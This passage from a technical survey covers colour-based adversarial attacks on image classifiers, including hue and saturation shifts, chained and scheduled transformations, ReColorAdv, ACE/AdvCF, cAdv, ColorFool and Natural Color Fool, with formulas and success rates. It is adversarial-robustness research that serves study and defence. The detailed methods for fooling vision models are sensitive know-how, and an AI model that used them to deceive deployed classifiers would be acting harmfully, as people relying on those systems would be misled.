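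An attacker doesn't have to accept those limits. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses random factors from 0.1 to 1.9 for both saturation and contrast. At a saturation factor of 0.1, the burnt-orange pixel becomes (200, 188, 184), which is almost grey. A gradient-guided attack with that saturation range would surely fool ResNet-50 on more than 4.9% of images, though how many more is unknown. A fair comparison of hue and saturation would first have to match their ranges, perhaps by how different the results look to people.

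The range can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same ranges give quite different results on other pictures. Hsiung and colleagues attacked normally trained WideResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers:

| Attack | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| hue | 19.7% | 2.4% |
| saturation | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| brightness | 5.3% | 3.4% |
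| contrast | 2.9% | 1.8% |

On house numbers, the full colour wheel does less damage than a modest change of brightness. A digit can be any colour, so a network learns little from hue in the training pictures, whereas hue is more useful for recognising animals and vehicles. Hue seems to do the most damage on ImageNet because the attack allows a wide range of hues and because colour is informative for the classes there. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributes. A large hue shift may also sometimes change what a person would call the object, in which case some of the 34.3% are not really errors.

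### Several changes at once

Hsiung and colleagues also chain the changes together, so that each one starts from the picture the last one produced. On the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, accuracy falls with every addition:

| Changes in the chain | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| hue | 50.9% |
| hue, saturation | 45.8% |
| hue, saturation, tilt | 33.4% |
| hue, saturation, tilt, brightness | 25.8% |
| hue, saturation, tilt, brightness, contrast | 21.1% |
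| all of these and norm-bounded noise | 0.0% |

If the accuracy drops from the separate attacks added up, all five changes together would leave 28.2%. Chaining them is slightly more effective than that. The last row adds no information about colour because the noise alone reduces accuracy to 0%.

The order of some changes affects the result. If the burnt-orange pixel's brightness is increased by 0.2 and its contrast is then scaled by 1.3, it ends as (255, 170, 118), because the multiplication also enlarges the added brightness. With contrast first, it ends as (255, 155, 103). Shifting hue and scaling saturation gives the same picture in either order because they are separate coordinates in HSV, provided that the hue wraps properly.

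The order of the attacks also matters when the chain includes norm-bounded noise. Against an ImageNet network that had undergone norm-bounded adversarial training, a hue change followed by noise succeeded 72.3% of the time, while noise followed by a hue change succeeded 64.6% of the time. A plausible reason is that the attacker computes the noise for a specific image, and a later hue shift recolours both the image and the noise.

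Five changes can follow one another in 120 orders, too many to test on every image. Hsiung and colleagues get round this by making the order something a gradient can adjust:

1. They set up a square table of weights, with a row for each position in the chain and a column for each kind of change. Every row and column adds up to 1.
2. At each position they apply all the changes to the current picture and blend the results according to that row's weights. The final blend exists only for this calculation.
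3. They compute how the classifier's loss on the blend responds to each weight, and increase the weights that raise it.
4. They rescale the rows and columns, alternately, until the totals are close to 1 again.
5. A standard assignment method, the Hungarian algorithm, then turns the weights into a definite order with each change used once.

With this scheduling, the five changes cut the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet to 20.6%, compared with 31.2% when the attack orders them randomly. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy falls to 44.2% with scheduling and 59.7% with random ordering.

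Within the chain, the attack still adjusts one strength at a time. Adjusting all of them together did worse under scheduling, succeeding on 30.9% of images on the CIFAR-10 network, against 53.6% for the one-at-a-time method. Hsiung and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of variables. The troublesome conversion from RGB to HSV may also contribute, because joint adjustment has to pass gradients through it.

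The gradient method takes much less computation than a brute-force grid search. Trying ten settings for each of five changes makes 100,000 combinations, even with the changes applied in only one order. The gradient method needs 250 steps if it runs ten steps for each change from five starting points, and it also succeeded more often than the grid in the paper's comparison.

### The 2023 search for better sequences

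The chains so far use each change once. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023) allow repeats in *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*. The formulas and overall ranges are the same, but a change that appears twice gets half its range each time. For example, two tilts may each turn the picture by up to 5°, which keeps the total within 10°.

There are far too many sequences of up to eight changes to try them all, so Sun and colleagues search them with an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II. They begin with 20 random sequences and score each by the classifier's accuracy on the altered pictures and the L2 distance between those pictures and the originals, where lower is better for both. Over 20 rounds, the algorithm combines and mutates the sequences, keeping those that no other sequence beats on both measures, along with the next best. In every round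 the program also takes one of the leading sequences, tries replacing each of its entries in turn, and tests whether a longer sequence would do better. They use this search only to choose the changes and their order, and still use gradients to set the strength of each change.

The search used a VGG-19 network and at most a few hundred images. For CIFAR-10, the result was tilt, saturation, hue, saturation, contrast, tilt, brightness. For ImageNet, it was brightness, contrast, tilt, hue, saturation, brightness, tilt, saturation. Hue appears only once in each.

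Sun and colleagues then ran these sequences against other ordinary networks without searching again. The table compares them with the original chain of five changes, also applied in a fixed order.

| Network and data | Success of the five-change chain | Success of the evolved sequence |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 53.4% | 67.7% |
| GoogLeNet, CIFAR-10 | 44.5% | 66.3% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 88.4% | 97.2% |
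| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 70.9% | 87.8% |

The gains are large, but Sun and colleagues compared their attack with a reduced version of the earlier one. They gave the earlier attack two gradient steps per change, where Hsiung and colleagues had used ten, and gave their own sequences one. Their ImageNet tests used only 500 images. When both attacks could reorder their changes for each batch, the two performed almost equally on ImageNet, and the earlier attack was slightly ahead on one network, MobileNetV2 (98.8% to 98.2%).

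Sun and colleagues suggest that two half-sized changes beat one full-sized change because each repeat begins from a new random strength, which gives the attack another chance to escape a poor starting point. Their direct test is not very convincing, since tilting the picture once, twice and three times succeeded on 8.3%, 8.7% and 9.7% of images against a defended CIFAR-10 network. They concede that splitting a range doesn't strictly preserve it. For instance, if the saturation range becomes 0.85 to 1.15, two increases in a row can multiply saturation by 1.32, slightly over the original limit of 1.3.

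### One uniform shift under image-quality limits

In *Rethinking the Design of Backdoor Triggers and Adversarial Perturbations*, a journal paper accepted in 2024, Jiang, Li and colleagues return to a single colour shift for the whole picture. They add the same three numbers to every pixel, either in red, green and blue, in hue, saturation and value, or in the coordinates of another colour space. Their black-box attack needs the classifier's confidence scores but no gradients. Like the gradient-guided attacks, it uses the result of each attempt to choose the next.

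The search method is particle swarm optimisation. A swarm of 200 candidate shifts moves through the space of possible shifts for 20 rounds, so the attack makes 4,000 queries per image. Each candidate p has a velocity v, and in every round

v ← 0.1v + 2r₁(own best − p) + 2r₂(swarm's best − p), then p ← p + v

where r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Each candidate thus drifts towards the best shift it has found itself and the best that any candidate has found. "Best" means the lowest confidence in the correct label, with a penalty for pictures that differ too much from the original. A candidate within the limits always beats one outside them.

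Three measures set those limits. PSNR depends on the average squared difference between pixels, SSIM compares local patterns of light, dark and contrast, and LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to the two pictures. Higher PSNR, higher SSIM and lower LPIPS all mean greater similarity. Jiang and colleagues tightened and loosened all three limits on ImageNet, using shifts in CIELUV. The fourth column gives the PSNR limit as a typical (root-mean-square) change per component.

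| Lowest PSNR | Lowest SSIM | Highest LPIPS | Typical change allowed, in steps of 255 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.024 | 40 | 98.1% |
| 18 | 0.89 | 0.022 | 32 | 96.3% |
| 20 (default) | 0.90 | 0.020 | 26 | 95.3% |
| 22 | 0.91 | 0.018 | 20 | 91.8% |
| 24 | 0.92 | 0.016 | 16 | 85.8% |

The choice of limit affects the result, as it probably does for saturation in the earlier attacks. The colour space had less influence. At the default limits, success on ImageNet ranged from 93.1% in HSV to 96.5% in RGB, and HSV also had the lowest success rate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The number of queries mattered more. On CIFAR-10, with shifts in RGB, success rose from 86.7% with 1,000 queries to 97.6% with 4,000.

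These rates are hard to reconcile with those of Hsiung and colleagues, whose brightness attack could move every component by 51 steps but fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network only 3.3% of the time. A shift that treats red, green and blue separately can tint the picture as well as brighten it, which must help. But Jiang and colleagues report that even a randomly selected shift fooled their CIFAR-10 network on 59% of images, so the network may have been unusually sensitive. Their definition of success also doesn't exclude images the network misclassified before the attack, about 29% of the total on ImageNet. The paper gives the default LPIPS limit as 0.02 in its tables but 0.06 in one passage of the text. Until someone runs both attacks on the same networks, the rates above 90% are best read as results for these particular models.

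Jiang and colleagues tested whether image processing could counter the attack. Compressing the ImageNet pictures as JPEG files, which removes fine noise, reduced the attack's success only from 96.5% to 95.5%. Converting CIFAR-10 pictures to grey and letting a second network colour them in again worked much better. The attack's success fell from 97.6% to 8.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.1% to 88.3%. That required a colouring network trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and a classifier trained with colour-shifted images. With a colouring network trained on different pictures, clean accuracy fell to 79.7%.

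### Which attack is "the 2023 Hue and Saturation attack"?

The phrase suggests one method by one group, but no 2023 paper seems to have introduced an attack under that name. Several works fit the description:

- Hsiung and colleagues' paper, in its 2023 conference version, has a hue attack and a saturation attack. They are two separate attacks among several, and the first public version dates from 2022.
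- Sun and colleagues reuse both inside their evolved sequences.
- Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation*, use the same attacks for another purpose, to score network designs for robustness.
- *Imperceptible adversarial attack on S channel of HSV colorspace* (2023) changes saturation only, and its method is called SPGD.

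"Color backdoor", the 2023 conference version of Jiang and colleagues' work, is a less likely candidate because it describes a backdoor attack. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds altered pictures to the training data so that the trained model reacts to a chosen signal, in this case a fixed colour shift. The attacks in this section alter only the picture being classified.

The term "hue-and-saturation attack" predates 2023 and has a general sense. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) use it in *CARBEN*, an interactive demonstration of chained attacks, where they write that such an attack may occur when someone fits a filter to a camera lens. The label is best treated as a description of several works, not the name of a single one. These works differ in their ranges, their number of steps and even whether they change hue at all, so a success rate quoted for "the 2023 attack" means little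 without the paper it came from.

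## Attacks that remap colours with one function

Adding 40° to every hue treats reds, greens and blues alike. A function of colour gives the attacker more freedom. It can push reds towards orange, deepen the blues and leave the greens alone, as long as it treats each colour the same way wherever that colour occurs in the picture. Laidlaw and Feizi call this a functional attack and write it as

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

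where each x is the colour of one pixel and f is a single function that the attacker chooses. A norm-bounded attack would instead add a separate change to each pixel. The random-shift attack is the special case f(h, s, v) = (h + δ_H, s + δ_S, v), and a negative is the case f(x) = 1 − x.

A matrix can give f more freedom. In *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, Chen, Wang and Chen (2020) multiply every pixel's red, green and blue components by the same 3 × 3 matrix and add three constants, so the attacker chooses 12 numbers. They then assign each pixel to the nearest of 8 or 16 preset colours, such as black, red or cyan, and give each group its own matrix. The group depends only on the pixel's colour, so this is still one function of colour, though it can jump where two groups meet.

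With more groups, the successful images stayed closer to the originals. On CIFAR-10, their average SSIM score, which is 1 for identical pictures, rose from 0.85 with a single matrix to 0.93 with 8 groups and 0.94 with 16. On house numbers it rose from 0.63 to 0.84 with 8 groups and then hardly changed.

### ReColorAdv and its grid of colours

Laidlaw and Feizi's own attack, ReColorAdv, stores f as a table:

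1. The attack lays a regular grid of points over the colour space. In CIELUV the grid has 16 levels of lightness and 32 levels of each colour coordinate.
2. Each grid point stores the colour that will replace it.
3. Most pixels fall between grid points. The attack finds the small cube of eight grid points around the pixel's colour and averages their stored colours, giving nearer corners more weight (trilinear interpolation).
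4. It computes how the classifier's output responds to every stored colour, adjusts them all and repeats, for 300 steps in the main tests. It keeps the version with the lowest loss.

In RGB, the grid has 25 levels per component. If the levels are evenly spaced, the burnt-orange pixel (200, 80, 40) is closest to the grid point at about (202, 85, 43). That point contributes a third of the pixel's new colour, and the other seven corners of the surrounding grid cell contribute the rest.

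ReColorAdv's CIELUV grid has 16,384 points with three numbers each, or 49,152 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 colour components. Few pixels in a photograph have exactly the same colour, so a function that varied freely between similar colours could change pixels almost one by one. ReColorAdv needs further constraints to prevent this.

The first is a limit on how far any colour can move along each coordinate. The limit is 0.1 of the scale in RGB, or about 25 steps out of 255, and 0.06 in CIELUV. The paper describes the CIELUV limit as 6 units of lightness and 3 units of u and v, but its scaling formula gives 12 units of u and v. It is therefore unclear whether the attack restricts colour more tightly than lightness, as Laidlaw and Feizi intended.

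The second restraint is a smoothness term. The attack solves

minimise L_adv + λ × Σ ‖(f(gⱼ) − gⱼ) − (f(gₖ) − gₖ)‖₂

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring grid points gⱼ and gₖ, and λ is 0.05. L_adv is the margin by which the classifier's score for the correct label exceeds its highest score for any other label, and it is zero once the classifier is wrong. The difference f(g) − g is the movement of one grid point. If two neighbours both move by (5, 0, 0), their term is zero. If one moves by (5, 0, 0) and the other by (−5, 0, 0), it is 10. The term therefore penalises neighbouring colours for moving apart but puts no price on a large movement that they share.

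The grid's coarseness is a third restraint. When the grid had too many levels of lightness, the attack sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple. Laidlaw and Feizi reduced the number of levels so that light and dark versions of a colour would change together.

### Why CIELUV and not HSV

A limit on how far colours can move suits CIELUV better than RGB or HSV, because distance in CIELUV roughly matches visible difference. In one of the paper's examples, the RGB version of the attack leaves bright green blotches, but the CIELUV version does not.

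The conversion from RGB to HSV has abrupt slopes, so Laidlaw and Feizi used an approximation that maps colours into a hexagonal pyramid instead of the usual cone. They also say that HSV was designed for transmitting video signals, but it originated in painting programs.

HSV was rejected for reasons other than attack strength. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the approximate HSV version left 2.1% accuracy, compared with 4.4% for CIELUV and 8.2% for RGB. However, HSV's figure may be lower only because its limit allowed more visible changes.

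### Results on CIFAR-10, alone and combined

Laidlaw and Feizi combined ReColorAdv with two other attacks. One adds norm-bounded noise of up to 8/255 per component. The other, StAdv, slightly warps the picture by shifting pixels small distances along a smooth flow. They optimised the combined attacks together. The table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks. TRADES is a training method designed to resist norm-bounded noise.

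| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training on noise | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.2% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| ReColorAdv | 3.0% | 50.6% | 59.2% |
| noise | 0.0% | 30.6% | 53.6% |
| warping | 0.9% | 16.0% | 26.6% |
| ReColorAdv and noise | 0.0% | 8.9% | 22.0% |
| ReColorAdv and warping | 0.8% | 11.7% | 17.5% |
| noise and warping | 0.0% | 2.7% | 8.6% |
| all three | 0.0% | 2.2% | 5.7% |

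The ordinary network is a poor test of combined attacks, because noise alone already reduces its accuracy to zero. On the TRADES network, ReColorAdv alone lowers accuracy by 25.2 points and noise alone by 30.8. Even if the two attacks fooled entirely different images, the network would still classify 28.4% of the test set correctly under each attack separately. Under the combined attack, it classifies only 22.0% correctly. At least 6% of the test images are therefore misclassified only when the attacker combines the two.

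Laidlaw and Feizi prove that combining a colour-remapping function with small separate changes to each pixel can produce images that neither attack can produce alone. For example, suppose two grey pixels both have the value 200, and an attacker may darken the whole picture by 20% and then change each pixel by up to 8. The attacker can turn the two pixels into 168 and 160. Remapping alone can't do this because it gives identical pixels the same new value, and changes of up to 8 are too small to move a pixel from 200 to 160.

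Recolouring adds less once the attacker has both noise and warping, lowering accuracy by a further 2.9 points on the TRADES network and half a point on the other defended network. Some of these figures also depend on how long the attack runs. ReColorAdv alone left the TRADES network at 64.8% accuracy after 100 steps and 59.2% after 300, so a longer run might lower it further.

The colour space matters much more on the defended networks. The RGB version of ReColorAdv reduced the TRADES network's accuracy only from 84.4% to 81.3%, probably because its limit keeps every component within about 25 steps of the original, which is closer to what the training covered. The CIELUV limit allows larger RGB changes. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, measured changes of up to 64 steps when they ran ReColorAdv on ImageNet pictures.

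Later researchers have used ReColorAdv to test whether robustness extends to attacks not used in training. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses it as one of five test attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) also includes it, and reports that a network trained against L2-bounded noise had 90.0% accuracy on clean images but only 33.9% under recolouring.

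### From a grid to a curve

ReColorAdv's function is hard to describe because it consists of a grid of thousands of stored colours. Photo-editing programs offer simpler curves, which give a new value for each old value of red, green or blue. Laidlaw and Feizi's tests suggest that an attacker loses little by using curves. In RGB, replacing the grid with separate functions for red, green and blue raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack only from 8.2% to 9.3%.

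Zhao, Liu and Larson used this idea in two attacks. They introduced Adversarial Color Enhancement (ACE) in a 2020 paper of that name. They developed ACE into Adversarial Color Filter (AdvCF) in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (2020, final version 2023).

Both attacks divide the scale from 0 to 1 into K equal pieces and draw a straight line across each. If a component x falls in piece k, AdvCF changes it to

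F(x) = [θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁ + (Kx − (k − 1)) × θₖ] / θ_sum

where θ₁ to θ_K are the parameters and θ_sum is their total. Each parameter's share of the total is the height that the curve climbs across its piece. ACE uses the same formula but requires the parameters to add up to 1, so it needs no division. When all the parameters are equal, the curve is a straight diagonal and the picture doesn't change.

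Take K = 4 and the burnt-orange pixel's green component, 80. On the scale from 0 to 1 this is 0.314, which lies in the second piece. All four parameters start at 0.25. Suppose the attack doubles the first to 0.5, so that the total is 1.25. Then

F(0.314) = [0.5 + (4 × 0.314 − 1) × 0.25] / 1.25 ≈ 0.451

and the green component becomes 115. The steeper first piece has lifted everything above it, and the division by the total has flattened the other three pieces to make room. The next table applies this curve to green only.

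| Colour | Before | After | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| burnt orange | 200, 80, 40 | 200, 115, 40 | 15° to 28° |
| pale green | 120, 200, 153 | 120, 211, 153 | 145° to 142° |
| mid-grey | 128, 128, 128 | 128, 153, 128 | none to 120° |
| pure red | 255, 0, 0 | 255, 0, 0 | unchanged |

Zhao and colleagues normally use 64 pieces per curve and process red, green and blue independently. If each colour has its own curve, the attacker adjusts 192 numbers.

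### How the attack finds its curve

The two attacks restrain the curve differently. ACE minimises

L_adv + λ × Σ (θᵢ − 1/K)²

with λ = 5, so moving a parameter away from its starting value costs something but no fixed limit applies (apart from the range 0 to 1). AdvCF replaces the penalty with a bound. After every gradient step, it clips each parameter to the range from 1/K to ε/K. Only the parameters' shares of the total matter, so the attack can still flatten one piece by raising the others.

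With ε = 1 the curve can't change at all, and with ε = 16 its steepest piece can be at most 16 times as steep as its flattest. Every piece slopes upward, so the curve preserves the order of values from dark to light.

Zhao and colleagues wanted an explicit bound so that they could test a classifier at different attack strengths. On Inception-v3, raising ε increased the success rate and made the colour changes more obvious. Reducing the number of pieces from 64 to 8 cut the running time by 25% and the success rate by 15%. A random search over the same parameters did much worse even with ten times as many trials, and adding pieces made the random search harder. The gradient clearly helps in this attack, though it is of little use for choosing a single hue shift.

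One variant of the attack makes the curve imitate an Instagram filter by penalising differences between the recoloured picture and a filtered version. The Nashville filter alone lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2%. A curve optimised to fool the classifier while staying close to that filter's style lowered accuracy to 8.7%.

### White-box success and transfer

With white-box access, ACE fooled five ImageNet networks on 93.2% to 99.9% of images, and AdvCF with ε = 16 fooled the same five on 88.7% to 99.5%. Both attacks succeeded least often on Inception-v3.

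Transfer is less certain. Every attack in the next table used Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The other columns show how often the same images fooled other networks. The first three rows come from the ACE paper and the last three from the AdvCF paper.

| Attack and limit | Inception-v3 | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv, 16/255 | 79.3% | 9.8% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| ReColorAdv, 51/255 | 89.2% | 31.2% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
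| ACE | 93.2% | 41.1% | 16.4% | 14.9% |
| ReColorAdv, 0.18 | 90.0% | 56.5% | 36.8% | 37.0% |
| AdvCF, ε = 16 | 88.7% | 62.1% | 35.8% | 29.7% |
| norm-bounded noise, 16/255 | 100.0% | 30.1% | 34.5% | 36.7% |

The two halves of the table are not comparable, although AdvCF seems to transfer twice as well as ACE to ResNet-50 and VGG-19. ReColorAdv, which is in both halves, improves just as much from the first to the second, even though its limit is slightly tighter in the second (0.18 against 51/255, or 0.20). The paper behind the second half used a learning rate ten times higher for ReColorAdv. The ACE paper also counted transfer only on images to which both networks gave the same label before the attack.

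The last three rows also do not show which attack transfers best, because Zhao and colleagues tuned the other attacks to match AdvCF's transfer rates. They did this to compare other properties, such as speed and appearance. AdvCF took 12 seconds per image and ColorFool took 40, while people preferred ReColorAdv's images to AdvCF's about two times in three.

Yuan and colleagues ran ReColorAdv and ACE with their default settings. Images made against Inception-v3 raised ResNet-50's error rate from 7.5% on clean images to 15.9% with ReColorAdv and 15.5% with ACE. Images made against ResNet-18 raised it to 38.1% and 18.3%, respectively. ReColorAdv can therefore transfer much better than ACE, depending on the surrogate model.

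### What one function can and cannot do

The table of four colours shows three changes that a uniform hue shift can't make. The curve moves orange and pale green in opposite directions round the colour wheel. It tints grey, which has no hue to shift. It also raises the pale green's value from 200 to 211, whereas the random-shift attack holds value fixed.

Control over brightness matters a great deal. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a CIFAR-10 network that converts every picture to greyscale first, and ReColorAdv still reduced its accuracy from 88.3% to 4.1%. In transfer tests by Yuan and colleagues, ReColorAdv images made against Inception-v3 raised VGG-19's error rate by 8.5 points over clean images, and by 7.7 points when both sets were converted to grey. Most of the ReColorAdv effect that transfers here therefore seems to come from changes in brightness. Converting to grey reduced the increase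 much more for ACE, from 12.7 points to 4.1, and also for random shifts. *ALA* (2022) describes an attack that targets lightness directly, also with a curve that only rises.

However, these attacks can't make every colour change that a hue shift can. ReColorAdv limits how far each colour can move, so it can't turn a green frog purple. A curve filter keeps channel values of 0 and 255 fixed, so it can't change pure red, yellow, green, cyan, blue or magenta, which are the colours that a hue shift alters most.

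A function of colour alone changes identical pixels in the same way. An area of flat colour therefore stays flat, which prevents speckle, but the attacker also can't turn a wooden table blue without doing the same to any skin of exactly the same colour.

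## Attacks that recolour by image content

An attack that turns a table blue without changing a person's skin has to identify which pixels belong to the table. It also needs information about which colours a table can plausibly have. Walls, curtains and umbrellas look ordinary in almost any colour, but people are used to seeing skin, grass and sky in a fairly narrow range of colours and tend to notice anything outside it. An attack that makes large changes only to objects such as walls and umbrellas may be able to alter pixels a lot without making the picture look odd.

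Between 2019 and 2022, three research groups built attacks that recolour an image according to its content. The attacks differ mainly in their source of plausible colours. cAdv uses a neural network that colours in black-and-white photographs, ColorFool uses a short list of hand-written rules, and Natural Color Fool uses a library of colours that occur in real pictures.

### cAdv: steering a network that colours in photographs

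A colourisation network predicts the colours of a greyscale picture. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, by Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, uses an existing network of this kind that also accepts colour hints from a user. The network's inputs are the lightness of every pixel, a few hints (values of a and b in CIELAB), and a mask that marks where the hints apply. It predicts a and b for every pixel, and these are combined with the original lightness to produce the colour picture.

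cAdv leaves the colourisation network as it is and adjusts the advice:

minimise J(F(C(x_L, h, m)), t) over h and m

Here x_L is the lightness of the picture, h the hints, m the mask, C the colourisation network and F the classifier. The attack is targeted at label t, and J is a loss that falls as the classifier becomes more confident in t. The gradient runs back through the classifier and the colourisation network to the hints. The attack stops when the classifier outputs t and its confidence changes by no more than 0.05 between steps.

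The colourisation network has learned to spread colour smoothly and stop at the edges of objects, so changing a hint tends to recolour a patch of the picture rather than scattered pixels.

Bhattad and colleagues also tried adjusting the weights of the colourisation network, which was easier to optimise but produced unrealistic colours. With "golf cart" as the target, the whole picture took on a green tint, and with "tench", a fish, a grey road turned blue. Golf carts usually stand on grass, so the classifier had probably learned to associate the label with green.

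Even with fixed weights, the attack could still paint a road purple. To discourage this, it starts from hints that carry the true colours of whatever seems least likely to vary:

1. Blur the a and b channels slightly and sort the pixels by colour into eight clusters.
2. For each pixel, take the colourisation network's probabilities for the possible colours and compute their entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
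3. Average the entropy over each cluster.
4. Place 50 hints with the true colours in the k clusters with the lowest averages.

For example, if a road pixel has a 90% chance of being grey and a 10% chance of being brown, its entropy is about 0.47 bits. An umbrella pixel with four equally likely colours has an entropy of 2 bits. The attack therefore gives the colour hints to the road, which has the lower entropy, and leaves the umbrella free to change colour.

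A larger k gives more realistic colours but a weaker attack. After JPEG compression, the share of images that still fooled ResNet-50 fell from 52% with k = 1 to 38% with k = 8. More hints also pull the colours towards the original, but with 500 hints the pictures often looked unrealistic again, because the attack had to fit its changes between too many fixed colours. Bhattad and colleagues chose k = 4 and 50 hints.

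With these settings they attacked correctly classified ImageNet pictures from ten classes. The table gives success and transfer rates.

| Attack and surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv on ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| cAdv on DenseNet-121 | 18.1% | 99.8% | 29.4% |
| cAdv on VGG-19 | 22.9% | 26.4% | 100.0% |
| norm-bounded noise on ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 17.3% | 13.0% |

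Images made to fool ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-152 only 14.1% of the time and an adversarially trained one 12.5% of the time. Taken alone, the second figure would make the defence seem more effective than it is, because most of the drop comes from changing the network and adversarial training adds little.

### ColorFool: rules for four kinds of region

*ColorFool*, by Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, needs no gradients. It begins with a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with one of 150 types of region, such as wall, person or tree. Four categories count as sensitive: people, vegetation, water and sky. The attack then shifts a and b for each region and keeps the lightness L:

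(L, a, b) → (L, a + αNₐ, b + αN_b), with α = n/N

Nₐ and N_b are random numbers, n is the number of the current trial and N the maximum number of trials. Early trials therefore make only small changes. The search ends as soon as the classifier changes its label.

In CIELAB, a runs from green (negative) to red (positive) and b from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The permitted shifts depend on the region:

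| Region | Where a full-strength shift may put the region's colours |
|---|---|
| person | no change |
| vegetation | a at or below 0 and b at or above 0 (green to yellow) |
| water, sky | a and b both at or below 0 (green to blue) |
| everything else | anywhere, with shifts of up to about 128 either way |

Suppose a lawn has *a* values from −40 to −10 and *b* values from 20 to 50. The attack may shift *a* by anything from −88, which takes the lowest value to −128, to +10, which takes the highest to 0. It may shift *b* by anything from −20 to +77.

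A wall painted the burnt orange from earlier, (200, 80, 40), has L, a and b values of about 50, 46 and 46. If the attack draws −120 for both shifts halfway through its trials, when α is 0.5, a and b each fall by 60, to about −14. The wall becomes (70, 126, 141), a greyish blue of the same lightness.

Many combinations of L, a and b, including every colour whose a value is near −128, lie outside what an ordinary screen can show. Forcing their RGB values into the range from 0 to 255 can change the lightness.

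ColorFool also doesn't choose a separate shift for each of the 150 region types. Under the formula as published, everything outside the four categories gets the same shift, including the wall, the table and the curtains. Vegetation, water and sky each get their own, so the shifts amount to eight numbers at most.

The paper tests the attack on 3,000 ImageNet pictures, the CIFAR-10 test set and 3,000 photographs of places. An attack counts as a success if it changes the classifier's label. The images in the next table come from attacks on ResNet-50, so the last two columns show how well they transfer to other classifiers.

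| Data set | Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ColorFool | 91.7% | 34.8% | 59.2% |
| ImageNet | ColorFool without region rules | 94.8% | 36.2% | 60.8% |
| ImageNet | random shifts | 88.9% | 54.0% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ColorFool | 97.5% | 25.4% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ColorFool without region rules | 95.6% | 25.5% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | random shifts | 86.3% | 42.9% | 70.4% |
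| places | ColorFool | 95.9% | 33.4% | 49.1% |
| places | ColorFool without region rules | 96.3% | 33.6% | 51.4% |
| places | random shifts | 93.6% | 56.3% | 71.3% |

The region rules barely weaken the attack. Without them, ColorFool also recolours the sensitive regions, yet it transfers hardly any better than the full version. This undermines the explanation in *ColorFool* that random shifts transfer better because they recolour those regions. A more likely reason is the factor α, which makes ColorFool start with tiny changes. Because ColorFool stops at the first success, many of its images have probably only just crossed the boundary between two labels. The random-shift attack can rotate the hue by half the colour wheel on its first trial.

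Because the shifts are random, two runs on the same picture can end differently. The paper repeated the attack 500 times on each of 13 ImageNet pictures, and most runs on a given picture ended in the same wrong label. At least for these pictures, the classifier seems especially prone to one wrong label per picture, which many different recolourings can produce.

### Natural Color Fool: borrowing colours from real pictures

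Yuan and colleagues object that ColorFool's list of sensitive regions rests on intuition, which varies from person to person. Their Natural Color Fool (NCF) replaces the list with a library of 3,000 colour distributions, each of which records the colours in an object and their proportions. To build the library, they took the 150 region types in ADE20K, the collection of labelled scenes used to train ColorFool's segmentation network. They sorted the examples of each type into 20 groups by colour and kept the colour distribution of one example from each group.

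For a new picture, the attack proceeds as follows.

1. A segmentation network finds the region types and the share of the picture that each one covers.
2. The attack draws one of the 20 distributions at random for each type and mixes them in proportion to area. If a picture is 60% sky, 30% grass and 10% car, the mixture is 60% sky colours, 30% grass colours and 10% car colours.
3. It recolours the whole picture so that its average colour and its spread of colours match the mixture.
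4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for 50 random mixtures and keeps the one that the surrogate classifier gets most wrong.
5. It refines that recolouring with 15 gradient steps on the surrogate.
6. It runs steps 2 to 5 ten times in all and returns the most damaging result.

The recolouring in step 3 is

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H, where T Σ Tᵀ = Σ_H

Here x is one pixel in CIELAB, and μ and μ_H are the average colours of the picture and of the mixture. Σ and Σ_H are their covariance matrices, which describe how much L, a and b each vary and how much they vary together. T is a 3 × 3 matrix. Many matrices satisfy the equation, and Yuan and colleagues use the one given by a standard method from optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

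With a single channel, T is the standard deviation of the mixture divided by that of the picture. Suppose b has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 8 in the picture, and an average of −5 and a standard deviation of 12 in the mixture. Then T is 12/8 = 1.5, and a pixel with b = 18 becomes 1.5 × (18 − 10) − 5 = 7. The gradient steps in stage 5 change each entry of T by at most 0.2.

NCF uses a picture's content to choose its new colours, but the formula applies the same matrix to every pixel. A table and skin that start out the same colour therefore end up the same colour. The formula can also change lightness, and it doesn't guarantee that the sky colours in the mixture end up in the sky.

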